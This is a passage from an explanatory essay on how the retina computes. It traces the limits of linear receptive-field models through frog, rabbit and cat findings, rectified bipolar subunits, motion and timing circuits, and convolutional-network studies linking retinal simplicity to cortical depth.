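A cell that combines both kinds of response can produce a clean but wrong result, which is harder to notice than a blank one. Suppose a cell receives independent signals s₁ and s₂ from two regions, each with the five values above, and fires 2 + s₁ + s₂² spikes. Its spike-triggered average is 0.5 for the first region and exactly zero for the second. When the experimenter then estimates N, the average spike count follows a straight line, 4 + s₁. The cell therefore appears to be linear and to ignore the second region. Yet the second region causes 58% of the variation in the cell's firing, which looks like noise in a single recording.

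An experimenter can catch this error by repeating the same noise sequence, because real noise will differ from one repeat to the next while the effect of s₂ will not. They can also measure how widely the stimuli before spikes are spread, as well as their average. In this example, the variance of s₂ is 2 over the whole recording but 2.7 before spikes, which shows that the second region matters. Methods based on spread have limits too. *What causes a neuron to spike?* applied both the average and the spread to a very simple model neuron, one that accumulates input, slowly leaks it and fires at a threshold. The standard techniques did not recover the right answer, which was known because the neuron was a model.

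Chichilnisky notes that white noise can in principle characterize cells of any complexity, but that the more general analysis needs very large data sets and gives results that are hard to interpret. The simpler analysis was therefore attractive for practical reasons, regardless of what the cells computed.

### Why the fits looked good

Chichilnisky tested the model against repeated stimuli, and it performed very well. He fitted it to a monkey ganglion cell using one noise sequence, then used it to predict the cell's responses to another. On the tenth repeat, the model's prediction was off by 0.384 spikes per 15-millisecond bin, while the average of the cell's nine earlier responses was off by 0.382. For a second cell, the model's error was 0.499, somewhat worse than the 0.465 from a long series of repeats. Across 25 monkey cells, the model generally came close to the best accuracy possible.

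But in this test the whole screen brightened and dimmed together, so it could not show how a cell combines different signals from different places. Suppose a cell rectifies the signals from two regions before adding them, so that its response is max(0, s₁) + max(0, s₂). Under uniform flicker, s₁ and s₂ both equal s, and the response is 2 max(0, s), so a linear-nonlinear model fits it perfectly. But if one region brightens by 1 while the other dims by 1, the cell's response is 1, whereas the fitted model adds the signals first, gets zero and predicts no response.

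A random checkerboard varies across space, but it hardly ever contains the things an animal needs to see. If each square is either black or white and the screen changes 75 times a second, a particular edge across a block of four by four squares will appear about once every 15 minutes. The same edge moving through three particular positions in three successive frames will appear about once in 120,000 years. Looser versions of the pattern occur much more often, but they are still a tiny part of the recording, so a cell's special response to them barely affects the average.

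Random flicker also keeps average brightness and contrast constant. Chichilnisky counts this as an advantage because it keeps the cell in one state of adaptation. But it also means that a good fit is weak evidence of how the cell behaves when the light or contrast changes. He acknowledges that the model does not account for adaptation, and leaves open how well it predicts responses to "very different stimuli".

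Each of these choices made sense for measuring a filter. Together they meant that researchers mostly measured which filter a cell applied and seldom tested whether it applied one at all. *Eye Smarter than Scientists Believed* (Gollisch and Meister, 2010) later described the classic receptive field as, in some cases, a "crude average" of a cell's behaviour under stimuli that do not properly probe its function.

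### The frog, the rabbit and the Y cells

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues raised this objection in 1959, before most of the quantitative work began. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* argued that laws found with small spots of light could be true and still misleading. It compared the eye to a man who watches the clouds and reports them in code to a weather station. Someone who sees the same sky can work out the code, but someone who tests him with flashes of light will not, even though the man does respond to light.

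They therefore showed frogs things that matter to frogs. They placed a metal hemisphere in front of the eye and used magnets to move objects around its inner surface while they recorded from fibres in the optic nerve. They sorted nearly all the fibres into four groups:

- Contrast detectors fire when a sharp edge enters the receptive field, and continue if it stays there.
- Convexity detectors fire at small dark objects and at corners, but not at straight edges.
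- Moving-edge detectors fire at any visible edge, but only while it moves.
- Dimming detectors fire when the light falls, most strongly when it falls at the centre of the field.

The convexity detectors are the hardest to explain with a filter. The researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog, and the fibre did not respond. When they moved an object the size of a fly across the still photograph, it responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, the response vanished. In a weighted sum, the effects of the photograph and the object would add up, so the object should have had the same effect either way. A filter followed by a threshold could explain this only if the moving photograph continually lowered the sum enough to hide the object's effect.

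The moving-edge detectors in this experiment were the fibres Hartline had seen fire at both the start and the end of a flash, and the dimming detectors were the ones he had seen fire only when it ended. His descriptions were accurate for spots of light, but nobody could have inferred from them how the fibres would respond to a moving edge.

Lettvin and colleagues did not offer a rival model that others could fit to data. They thought it was hardly possible to measure how a fibre's response varied with every property of a moving pattern, and preferred to name the quality that each group of fibres seemed to detect, although some fibres fell between the first two groups. The frog was also easy to regard as a special case. It has no central area of sharp vision, its eyes do not follow prey, and it will starve surrounded by food that does not move. The researchers had chosen it partly because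 its visual system was simpler than ours.

The next exception came from a mammal, the rabbit. In 1964, Horace Barlow, Richard Hill and William Levick described ganglion cells that respond strongly to movement in one direction and little or not at all to movement in the opposite direction. Gollisch and Meister note that a spot needs to travel only about a tenth of the way across the receptive field to trigger this response, and that for some directions the cell stays silent whatever the object looks like. The difference of Gaussians cannot produce this behaviour because it depends only on distance from the centre, and so treats all directions alike.

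Researchers could also treat this finding as specific to certain species. Enroth-Cugell and Robson knew in 1966 that direction-selective cells were common in rabbits and squirrels, so they checked each cat cell for selective responses to motion before collecting data with moving gratings. They found none, in agreement with earlier work on cats. Because the cat had become a standard animal for studying mammalian vision, researchers could accept the rabbit results and still keep the standard model.

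Enroth-Cugell and Robson placed a grating so that its appearance brightened one half of the receptive field exactly as much as it darkened the other. A cell that adds up light with fixed weights should not respond to this, and some cells, which they called X cells, did not respond. Y cells fired both when the grating appeared and when it disappeared, wherever it was placed. They also fired faster on average whenever a grating drifted past, while X cells' firing only rose and fell in time with the stripes. Later work traced the Y cells' behaviour to small regions whose signals are rectified before the cell adds them.

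Of the 128 fibres, 103 belonged to Y cells. The model that became standard therefore described a minority of the sample, although the sample was probably skewed. Y cells tend to have larger receptive fields, and Enroth-Cugell and Robson suspected that they also had thicker fibres, the only kind that some of their electrodes picked up. In their joint 1983 lecture, published in 1984, Robson said that most cells recorded with an electrode inside the eye behave more or less linearly. This evidence doesn't establish how common each type is, but the existence of Y cells means that a single weighted sum cannot describe the output of the cat's retina as a whole.

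Neuroscientists knew about frog fibres, direction-selective cells and Y cells, but still saw the retina as mainly a filter and treated these findings as additions. Gollisch and Meister report that almost all textbooks and review articles taught this view, including a 1999 review that Meister had co-written. They say researchers who studied later visual areas also adopted it, at least implicitly. Outside neuroscience, the roboticist Hans Moravec used it to estimate the computing power of the brain.

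The retina's anatomy had also given reason to doubt that it was a simple filter. Gollisch and Meister point out that the horseshoe crab adapts to light and sharpens its image within a single layer of photoreceptors. A vertebrate retina has at least 50 types of cell in precisely wired layers, far more than those two jobs require.

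## What the retina turned out to compute

The mismatch between the retina's supposed job and its anatomy has grown since Gollisch and Meister pointed it out in 2010. Newer counts of its cell types are more than double the roughly 50 they cited. *Integrated multi-omics single cell atlas of the human retina* lists over 110 types, based on about 2.4 million cells from 55 donors. *Spatial organization of the mouse retina at single cell resolution by MERFISH* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 120 subtypes of neuron.

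Estimates of the number of ganglion cell types have risen too. Gollisch and Meister put it at about 15 in mammals. Roska and Meister (2014), in *The Retina Dissects the Visual Scene into Distinct Features*, put it at about 20, and Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, at about 40. The highest figure may fit mice better than people, since Chichilnisky told Open Philanthropy in 2020 that humans have about 20 types and mice perhaps 40.

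The layout of the retina suggests that these cell types differ in ways that matter for vision, and not only in which genes are active, which is how researchers now sort many of the cells. Cells of one type are regularly spaced and together cover the whole retina, largely regardless of where other types are. In the mouse, every cone (a photoreceptor for daylight) connects to ten bipolar cells, each of a different type.

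Still, a long list of types doesn't prove that the retina computes much. Some ganglion cells fit the old picture closely, with firing that roughly tracks a weighted average of the light in their receptive field. Roska and Meister call these cells pixel sensors. Their best example is the midget cell in the fovea, the small central patch of the primate retina that provides the sharpest vision. It receives its excitation mostly from one bipolar cell, which receives input from one cone. Roska and Meister expected a few types to be pixel sensors and many others to be feature detectors, whose firing depends on something more specific, such as the speed of motion in one direction. According to Meister, a retina designed only to compress its input by removing redundancy should have just two types of ganglion cell, an ON type for brightening and an OFF type for dimming.

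### Filter, rectify, then add

Most explanations of the other ganglion cells start from one arrangement. Bipolar cells filter the image, their output synapses rectify the result, and the ganglion cell adds up whatever passes. Each bipolar cell supplies one subunit, a small region within the receptive field whose signal is rectified before it joins the others. In the notation of the linear-nonlinear model, the response becomes

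R(s) = v₁N(w₁ · s) + v₂N(w₂ · s) + … + vₙN(wₙ · s),

where wᵢ is the filter of subunit i, N is the rectifying curve, and vᵢ is the weight that the ganglion cell gives to that subunit.

The cat's Y cell, which fires both when a grating appears and when it disappears, shows what the extra step does. Suppose two subunits each cover one stripe of a fine grating, and the grating shifts by one stripe. One subunit's patch brightens by 1 and the other's dims by 1. The next shift reverses these changes.

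| Event | Subunit A | Subunit B | Plain sum | Sum after rectification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shift | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second shift | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |

The rectified sum is 1 both times, so the cell fires at every shift. A linear-nonlinear model rectifies only after adding, so it would give 0 both times. Rectified subunits also explain how a Y cell can respond to gratings much finer than its receptive field.

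There is good evidence that the subunits are bipolar cells. According to Gollisch and Meister, bipolar cells match the subunits in size, and the signals they pass to ganglion cells can be strongly rectified. The arrangement discards information. A Y cell's firing follows the speed of a moving texture but depends little on its pattern or direction. Two Y cells responding to different parts of the same moving object can therefore fire in the same rhythm, which marks the parts as moving together.

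The retina uses a similar arrangement to detect very dim light. In near darkness, a rod (the photoreceptor for dim light) may absorb a single photon while dozens of its neighbours produce only electrical noise. Suppose the photon produces a signal of 1, and each of 25 rods has noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Adding the rods' signals gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 × √25 = 1.5, which hides the photon's signal. If each rod's signal must exceed 0.9 before being added, noise alone gets through from at least one rod only about 3% of the time, while the photon's signal still gets through about 63% of the time. Recordings from mouse retinas show such a threshold at the synapse between rods and rod bipolar cells. It blocks 50% to 75% of single-photon signals, yet it is close to the setting that best separates signal from noise.

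Meister notes that this kind of model can in principle compute any function of space and time, given enough subunits and the right filters. That flexibility helps explain how one basic design could serve dozens of cell types. It also makes a good fit less informative, because the model can match the data even when it has the wrong circuit. The evidence for a particular circuit therefore has to come partly from the cells in between, and it is stronger for some computations than for others.

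### Circuits for motion, timing and switching

Even when an animal fixes its gaze, small drifts and tremors of the eye move the whole image across the retina, so local motion alone doesn't show that an object has moved. Object-motion-sensitive ganglion cells respond to the difference between local motion and background motion. Researchers tested this in salamander retinas by placing one jittering grating over the middle of a cell's receptive field and another around it. The cells fired when the two gratings moved independently and stayed nearly silent when they moved together.

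The centre of the receptive field works like a Y cell, adding up rectified signals from bipolar cells. Similar motion-sensitive circuits in a wide surrounding region excite polyaxonal amacrine cells, which spread far across the retina and inhibit the output terminals of the bipolar cells in the centre. The effect of this inhibition depends on its timing. If the central texture moves at moments 1, 4 and 6, it causes one unit of excitation each time. If the background moves at the same moments, one unit of inhibition blocks each unit of excitation. If the background instead moves at moments 2, 5 and 7, the same amount of inhibition arrives when there is no excitation to block, and all three units get through. Measuring only total excitation and total inhibition would show no difference between the two cases.

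This circuit may explain why the frog fibre responded to a fly-sized object moving across a still photograph but not to the object and photograph moving together. It also shows that the choice of stimulus can hide a computation. Gollisch and Meister report that object-motion-sensitive cells have ordinary centre-surround receptive fields when tested with white noise, because no patch of the image moves against its background in random flicker. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) note in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* that the computation occurs only two synapses after edge enhancement, yet researchers discovered it decades later. They point out that pathways which cancel each other are hard to find because their net effect is zero.

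Another circuit, studied in mice, responds to approaching objects. Researchers used a fluorescent genetic label to help identify one type of OFF ganglion cell. These cells respond strongly to an expanding dark spot, which mimics an approaching dark object, but do not fire when the spot moves sideways. Dimming excites them through OFF bipolar cells, while brightening inhibits them through ON bipolar cells and amacrine cells. A dark object moving sideways dims the retina at its front edge and brightens it at its rear edge, so the two effects cancel. An approaching dark object dims the retina all around its edge, so it only excites the cells.

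A plain weighted sum could do that much. But the cells also respond when the rest of the scene gets brighter as the spot expands, and this requires rectification, which counts only the part of each signal above a threshold. Suppose the spot dims two patches by 5 units each while eight other patches brighten by 1.5 units each. A plain sum of the dimming minus the brightening is 10 − 12 = −2, so the cell would not fire. With a threshold of 2, the dimming patches contribute 3 each and the brightening patches contribute nothing, so the total is 6 and the cell fires.

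The wiring of this circuit is less certain than its behaviour. The researchers who described it conjectured that the inhibition passes through AII amacrine cells, whose electrical connections would be fast enough to keep up with the excitation. In dim light, the same cells pass signals from rods into the cone pathway, and the signals cross those electrical connections in the opposite direction. Meister concludes from such cases that it isn't useful to assign a separate function to each cell type in the circuit.

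It is also unclear whether animals use these cells as approach detectors. The best evidence that an animal relies on such a signal comes from a different circuit, in the frog. When a large dark patch expands, the frog's dimming detectors fire in synchronized waves. A drug that suppresses these waves also stops frogs from escaping an approaching dark object. In mice, however, some ganglion cells that respond to expanding dark objects also respond to objects that simply appear, even though mice do not flee from these. Meister therefore thinks that the escape response probably depends on later brain areas combining signals from several types of ganglion cell.

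Motion anticipation compensates for the slow response of cones, which take several tens of milliseconds to reach their peak. In that time, a well-served tennis ball travels about two metres. Experiments found that the wave of ganglion cell activity travels level with a moving object or along its leading edge, rather than trailing behind it as it would if nothing corrected for the delay. In salamanders, this compensation works well for objects with the size and speed of the small insects they eat.

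This can happen without any cell predicting anything. A receptive field has some width, so a ganglion cell begins to fire before the object reaches the middle. By itself, that width would also keep the cell firing for just as long after the object passed the middle. But a gain control lowers the cell's sensitivity once it starts to respond. Suppose the object's effect on the cell at five successive moments is 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, and the cell divides each value by one plus the total of its earlier responses. The responses are 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and about 0.2. Their average time is about 2.4 instead of 3, which would cancel a delay of roughly half a moment. The real cell's filter also turns from excitation to suppression over time, which helps to cut off the late firing.

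The anticipation fails where one would expect it to, given this mechanism. The activity falls behind low-contrast objects, which activate the gain control only weakly. When an object turns sharply, the activity continues straight ahead for a few tens of milliseconds before it catches up. If the object reverses direction, many ganglion cells near the turning point fire a brief burst together. Gollisch and Meister knew of no explanation for this burst in 2010.

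The omitted-stimulus response, studied in the salamander, involves timing without motion. When a light flashes at a steady rate and one flash is left out, some ganglion cells fire a large burst at about the time the missing flash was due. At 6 to 12 flashes per second, the delay of the burst is proportional to the interval between flashes, so the retina must somehow retain information about the rhythm.

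By 2010, there were two rival models. In one, the flashes set up an oscillation in the retina that locks onto their rhythm and continues when the sequence stops. The other needs no oscillator, because the combination of signals from ON and OFF bipolar cells explains much of the effect. Gollisch and Meister expected experiments to settle the question soon. Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) argued in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* that neither model was adequate. Recordings suggested that bipolar cells do not adjust to the rhythm as the oscillator model requires. In the other model, the flash rate changed when the burst started but not when it peaked, whereas in the retina the peak follows the rhythm. The paper proposed a third mechanism, with two OFF pathways and one ON pathway that have different timing. Changing the flash rate shifts the balance between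 two of the pathways, which moves the burst. A small model of just these three pathways reproduced the main features, but the proposal still needs to be tested on real cells.

Some salamander ganglion cells can switch between inputs. They receive signals from both ON and OFF bipolar cells but normally respond mostly to dimming. After a sudden shift of the image in the periphery, such as a turn of the head would cause, they respond to brightening instead for some hundred milliseconds. In simplified form,

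response = g × ON signal + (1 − g) × OFF signal,

where the periphery sets g. A model with one fixed set of weights can't do this, because here one part of the image changes the weights on another part.

A wide-field amacrine cell that responds strongly to the peripheral shift probably causes the switch. Electrically stimulating one such cell substantially changed the balance between ON and OFF signals in nearby ganglion cells, which is direct evidence that it can cause the switch. The proposed circuit also requires a second amacrine cell to release the ON pathway from inhibition, but the evidence for that cell is indirect. Gollisch and Meister could not say what purpose the switch serves.

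Receptive fields also change on a slower timescale. After several seconds of exposure to horizontal bars, a ganglion cell becomes less sensitive to horizontal patterns and more sensitive to vertical ones. This may be because the bipolar terminals most active during the horizontal bars run low on the chemical they release, while the others recover. A receptive field measured in one visual environment may therefore not describe the same cell in another.

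### Tests with natural scenes

Each of these experiments used an artificial stimulus designed around one task. They showed what the retina can compute, but not how much those computations matter when an animal looks at an ordinary scene.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues recorded from salamander ganglion cells while showing the retina 50 minutes of natural photographs, which changed every second and jittered in between to imitate eye movements. They then trained a small convolutional network to predict the cells' firing. The network has three layers, each with a threshold, to match three places in the retina where strong rectification occurs. The first two layers have eight types of unit each, and the third represents the ganglion cells. The network was substantially more accurate than a linear-nonlinear model on images left out of training. Its accuracy came close to the limit set by the cells'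 own variability, although that limit was based on only five to ten repeats and would rise with more.

They then showed the trained network the classic artificial stimuli. Although its training data contained no moving objects or regular flashes, it reproduced motion anticipation, the burst after a reversal and the omitted-stimulus response. A network with the same architecture trained on white noise did not produce the omitted-stimulus response, and it showed several other effects less strongly. This suggests that ordinary scenes engage much of the circuitry that researchers had found with these stimuli, and that white noise engages less of it.

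However, the network trained on jittered photographs did not show object-motion sensitivity. The team suspected this was because nothing in the photographs moved against its background. When they trained new networks on the retina's responses to films of swimming fish, the sensitivity appeared. So a model can predict responses to natural images almost as well as the data allow and still lack one of the retina's computations, if the test images don't require it.

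The team also compared the network's inner units with recordings from 43 bipolar and amacrine cells in other salamander retinas, which they had not used to train the network. For each cell, they found the unit whose response to white noise was most similar. These matches were about as close as the best matches among the recorded cells. That is impressive for a network trained only on the retina's output, and it makes the explanation of the omitted-stimulus response drawn from the network more credible.

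Despite the match, the network's structure differs from the retina's. Its units can both excite and inhibit, while most retinal neurons do only one of these. Some amacrine cells matched units in the first layer, so the layers do not correspond neatly to classes of cell. The network also takes in only the last 400 milliseconds of the stimulus, so it cannot model slow adaptation. Eight types of unit per layer were enough for this accuracy, although the retina has more anatomical cell types. The team suggests that some of these types may respond alike but send their signals to different cells.

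Tim Gollisch's group in Göttingen studied mammals and used more realistic eye movements. In *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes* (2024), Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues moved photographs across isolated marmoset retinas along gaze paths recorded from live marmosets. They were testing the efficient coding hypothesis, which holds that the retina removes redundancy before sending signals down the optic nerve. If it does, the responses of neighbouring ganglion cells should be less similar than the image patches the cells cover.

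OFF midget cells fitted the hypothesis, because neighbouring cells responded quite differently from each other. ON parasol cells, which have larger receptive fields, did not fit it. The responses of neighbouring ON parasol cells were almost as similar as the light that reached them, and more than 20% of the information from a single cell in such a pair could be redundant. Under white noise, all four cell types that the group examined had low redundancy, so a test with white noise alone would have supported the hypothesis.

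Rectified subunits explain how this redundancy arises. Suppose the gaze lands on a fine texture that brightens one subunit's patch by 1 and dims another's by 1. After rectification, the sum is 1 + 0 = 1 in an ON cell, which responds to brightening, and 0 + 1 = 1 in an OFF cell, which responds to dimming. Both cells therefore fire, as do many of their neighbours. The group found that ON and OFF parasol cells often fired together, especially when the gaze landed on areas with a lot of fine contrast. They suggest that this joint firing may help signal the presence of a relevant feature.

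To check this explanation, Karamanlis and colleagues fitted a model with a grid of identical subunits to the cells' responses to gratings and used it to predict responses to natural videos. The subunit model was more accurate than a standard linear-nonlinear model for most cell types in marmosets and mice, but not for two types of OFF cell in the mouse. A difference-of-Gaussians model fitted to the same gratings predicted the overall similarity between cells just as well, so that similarity is not in itself evidence for subunits. But the subunit model was better for parasol cells at the fixations where the two models disagreed most, and those fixations also contributed most to the joint firing. A filter therefore describes some cells well even when they respond to natural scenes, but misses much of what other cells do.

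### How well researchers understand the retina

Experts disagree about how complete this picture is. In 2019, Meister told Open Philanthropy that the retina's computations were "fairly well-understood" and that models could explain about 80% of the variance in its responses to natural scenes. A few months later, Chichilnisky said that the field was "not that close" to correctly reproducing the retina's code, although that goal might be in sight.

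Meister and Chichilnisky disagreed partly about what counts as understanding. Meister described a framework that explains known effects and predicts new ones. Chichilnisky asked for a model that reproduces every spike under every condition, as a designer of artificial retinas might. Such a model would have to cover all the types of ganglion cell, the correlations between cells and the differences between individuals, and nobody could test it on every possible image. Chichilnisky's laboratory had recorded about 50 billion spikes from some 500,000 ganglion cells, and he thought that even this might not be enough to show what the models were missing. It is also unclear which errors would matter to a person who had to see with such a model.

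By 2025, Meister was more confident and wrote that the study of the retina had reached "a remarkable state of completion". He describes three reviewers of a paper on a new retinal effect who independently remarked that the existing model already explained it, including some quantitative details. In his view, the subunit model, sometimes with separate amacrine inhibition, accounts for most of the effects described above once its parameters are set correctly. But the reviewers explained the effect after reading about it, and a model this flexible can fit many results. A prediction made before the experiment would be stronger evidence. Meister also acknowledges that no theory yet explains why the retina has the cell types it has.

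Newer measurements give a less complete picture than the 80% figure. D'Agostino, Zenkel and colleagues (2026), in *The openretina Project*, brought five public data sets from mice, salamanders and marmosets into one software package and evaluated a convolutional network on each in the same way. Their main measure allows for the fact that a cell never responds exactly the same way twice:

share explained = 1 − (E − σ²) / (V − σ²),

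where V is the total variance of the responses, σ² is the part due to random variation between repeats, and E is the model's mean squared error on single trials. If V is 10, σ² is 4 and E is 6, the model explains 1 − 2/6, or about 67%, of what any model could explain.

For models trained on films, the share ranged from 45% to 71%. Meister gave his 80% as a rough figure, without naming a data set or a measure, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The openretina scores also come from standard baseline models, and some depend on as few as three repeats, which makes σ² hard to estimate. Results varied widely even between data sets from the same species. D'Agostino and colleagues still conclude that current models leave a substantial part of the explainable variance unexplained, and that it isn't yet possible to tell how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the data.

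Some of the missing variance may come from the first stage of the standard model, which treats each bipolar cell as a linear filter. *Nonlinear spatial integration in retinal bipolar cells* (Schreyer and Gollisch, 2021) used recordings from inside salamander bipolar cells and found that many combine light from different places nonlinearly, before the rectification at their output. This changed how both bipolar and ganglion cells responded to fine detail, including in natural stimuli. *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina* (Raval, Oaks-Leaf and colleagues, 2026) found two nonlinear mechanisms in the primate outer retina, where photoreceptors pass on their signals. Both contribute significantly to responses to natural stimuli, and standard receptive-field models do not capture them well.

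Meister attributes the success of the linear assumption to the limited range over which many experiments vary the light, which recalls the earlier history of the ganglion cell. That range barely engages the nonlinear behaviour of the photoreceptors, whereas natural scenes can contain much larger local changes. The subunit model corrected the view of the ganglion cell as a simple filter by assuming simple filters one stage earlier, and that assumption is also wrong for at least some bipolar cells.

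## What decides how much a first stage computes

The ganglion cells that are most like plain filters are much more common in some animals than in others. One proposed explanation is that an animal with a smaller visual brain has to do more of the difficult processing in the eye. Researchers can test this idea in artificial networks by changing the depth while keeping the task and the images the same. If this explanation holds, the first layer of a deep network may be simple because so many layers follow it.

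### Frogs, mice and monkeys

Frogs have ganglion cells that respond to fly-sized moving objects. The most common ganglion cell in the mouse, the W3 cell, is also specialized. It makes up 13% of the mouse's ganglion cells and probably detects predators overhead. In primates, the most common type is the midget cell, Roska and Meister's best example of a pixel sensor. It makes up about half of all ganglion cells and more than 95% of those in the central retina. *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex* (Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the retina does more feature detection in species that devote less of the brain to vision.

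The comparison is confounded because species also differ in their predators, their prey and how much they rely on touch or hearing, as Slapik (2025) points out in *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*. A comparison within one animal avoids some of these problems. Primate midget cells mainly feed the long chain of cortical areas that recognizes objects. Direction-selective cells, found toward the edge of the primate retina, feed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that produces quick reactions in fewer steps. That fits the idea, although Slapik notes that these complex cells also connect to the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex.

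Mouse and primate retinas also have more in common than the contrast between W3 and midget cells suggests. Primates have parasol cells, which add up light nonlinearly, and mice have some cells that act much like pixel sensors. Gene activity suggests that the mouse's transient and sustained alpha cells are counterparts of the primate's parasol and midget cells. When Karamanlis and colleagues showed mouse and marmoset retinas films based on each species' own eye movements, the corresponding cells behaved very similarly. So mice and monkeys may differ more in how many of each kind of cell they have than in which kinds they have.

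Midget cells are also less linear than usually described. *Mapping nonlinear receptive field structure in primate retina at single cone resolution* reports that stimuli fine enough to target individual cones revealed nonlinear subunits in OFF midget cells. The layout of these subunits fits the known wiring from cones to bipolar cells.

Natural scenes seem to engage these subunits only weakly. Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, added a term for contrast to the linear-nonlinear model and fitted both versions to marmoset cells. The new version is

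R = N(I + wC),

where I is the usual weighted average of the light, C is the local contrast, measured as the standard deviation of the light within the receptive field, and w is a weight fitted to each cell. A cell that only averages light should gain nothing from the extra term. The table shows how much the term improved the correlation between predicted and actual firing.

| Cell type | White noise | Naturalistic film |
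|---|---|---|
| OFF midget | 9% | 0% |
| OFF parasol | 8% | 5% |
| ON parasol | 17% | 6% |
| Large OFF cells | 41% | 32% |

Sridhar and colleagues suggest that OFF midget cells have such small receptive fields that natural scenes contain too little structure within each one to matter. If so, these cells act as filters partly because of the input they receive.

The stimulus matters for other cells too. *Adaptation in cone photoreceptors contributes to an unexpected insensitivity* (Yu, Turner and colleagues, 2022) reports that ON parasol cells in macaques are surprisingly insensitive to spatial structure in natural images, whereas those in marmosets are among the most sensitive. *Retinal receptive-field substructure* (Zapp, Nitsche and Gollisch, 2022) describes how natural images can instead hide a cell's nonlinearity. The mouse's approach-sensitive OFF cell looks almost linear when experimenters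 flash natural images, but not when they use stimuli that change in more complex ways.

Even the cones contribute some nonlinearity. Raval and colleagues recorded from primate horizontal cells, which receive their input directly from cones. They showed each cell a patch of a natural image, then a uniform disc that would produce the same response in a cell that sums light linearly. The responses often differed and sometimes had opposite signs, mainly because cones respond more strongly to darkening than to equal brightening. Suppose eight parts of a patch darken by 1 and one part brightens by 9. The plain sum is +1. If cones respond 25% more strongly to darkening, the total is 9 − 10 = −1, and the cell responds as if the patch had become darker.

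In many natural scenes, the most common ganglion cell in primates behaves almost linearly, unlike the most common one in mice, but this doesn't show that the whole primate retina is linear. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that firm conclusions about species would require recording complete populations of ganglion cells, using the same natural scenes for every species.

### A model retina with an adjustable cortex

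Lindsey and colleagues used artificial networks to separate the effect of brain size from everything else that differs between species. They trained convolutional networks to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images, which are 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. Two convolutional layers represented the retina. The first had 32 channels, and the second, whose output represented the optic nerve, had a number that varied from 1 to 32 across networks. Next came a "cortex" of zero to four convolutional layers with 32 channels each, followed by two further layers that classified the image.

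The researchers trained ten networks of each design. They trained all the layers together, so the model retina learned whatever helped the whole network name the object. Accuracy rose with more retinal channels and with a deeper cortex, so both constraints limited the network's performance.

The model retina's bottleneck is narrower than the layers around it but no narrower than the image. Even with one channel, it outputs one number per pixel, so it is a much milder bottleneck than the human optic nerve.

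The researchers mapped receptive fields by starting from a blank image and calculating how much a small change in each pixel would alter a unit's output. For faint noise, this method is equivalent to the spike-triggered average, so it can miss the same kinds of computation. They therefore measured the linearity of the responses separately.

With 32 retinal channels, and so no bottleneck, the retina's output units mostly had oriented receptive fields, like edge detectors. With four channels or fewer, they had centre-surround fields, and oriented fields appeared one layer later, in the first layer of the cortex, the same order as in mammals. This pattern held for every depth of cortex except zero, where receptive field shapes varied between networks.

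The researchers also measured how round these fields were. They showed each unit bars at every orientation and divided its response at the best orientation by its response at right angles to that. A perfectly round field has a ratio of 1. In networks with one retinal channel and two cortical layers, the ratio averaged 1.56 at the retina's output and 3.05 in the next layer. Fields made of random noise averaged 1.97, so the retinal fields were rounder than expected by chance.

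Two variations helped show which part of the design mattered. In one, the researchers added a second narrow layer to represent the thalamus. Both narrow layers developed centre-surround fields, and oriented fields appeared only where the network widened again. In the other, each retinal unit could learn its own filter instead of sharing one with the rest of its channel. Centre-surround fields still appeared, and the units split into ON and OFF groups. The centre-surround fields therefore seem to depend on having few units rather than few types of unit.

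Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the network tends to learn centre-surround fields when it has to pass information through a narrow layer. A possible intuitive explanation is that a round filter responds to edges at any orientation. If a retina has only one channel and uses it to detect vertical edges, its output for a horizontal edge is zero everywhere, so the cortex gets no information about that edge. With 32 channels, the network can have a separate filter for each orientation.

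### Why a deeper cortex made the retina simpler

The researchers measured linearity by fitting a weighted sum of the pixels to each retinal unit's responses on 8,000 images and testing its predictions on 2,000 others. In networks with a bottleneck, the retina was more linear when the cortex had more layers. With one retinal channel and four cortical layers, the weighted sum accounted for about 90% of the variation in the retina's output.

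They explain this as a trade-off between passing on the image and starting to sort it into categories. A toy example shows why the two goals conflict. Suppose the retina can send one number about two neighbouring patches that differ in brightness by d, and the task is to detect an edge, whichever side is brighter.

| | Left side brighter | No edge | Right side brighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear retina sends d | −3 | 0 | 3 |
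| Nonlinear retina sends the size of d | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A cortex that can apply only one threshold needs the nonlinear retina, because no single threshold on d separates both kinds of edge from the blank. But the nonlinear signal no longer shows which side was brighter. A deeper cortex does better with the linear retina, because it can compute the size of d as max(0, d) + max(0, −d) and still use the sign for something else.

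Two measurements in the trained networks fit this explanation. The researchers could reconstruct the image from weighted sums of the retina's output more accurately when the cortex was deep. Simple classifiers trained on the same output were better at telling pairs of categories apart when the cortex was shallow. The trade-off also appeared within individual networks that had four retinal channels and a deep cortex, where the more linear channels tended to be worse at separating the categories.

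A linear retina can still help later layers separate categories. In the deepest networks with one channel, the retina's output did not separate the categories well, but the next layer separated them almost as well as the second cortical layer of a network without a bottleneck. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the retina with its best linear approximation and retrained the cortex. The first cortical layer still separated categories much better than the first layer of a network trained directly on the images. They attribute much of this advantage to whitening, which removes what neighbouring pixels have in common, much as lateral inhibition does in the horseshoe crab.

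### Replications and a rival explanation

In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) repeated the experiment with colour images and a series of controls, training 2,490 networks. To match the original results, they had to add regularization, which discourages a network from memorizing its training images. They called a unit opponent if its output rose above its response to a black image for some stimuli and fell below it for others. With a tight bottleneck, almost all the units in the narrow layer were opponent for both pattern and colour, but most units in the next layer were not. Networks with random weights showed no opponency, so the trained networks had learned it.

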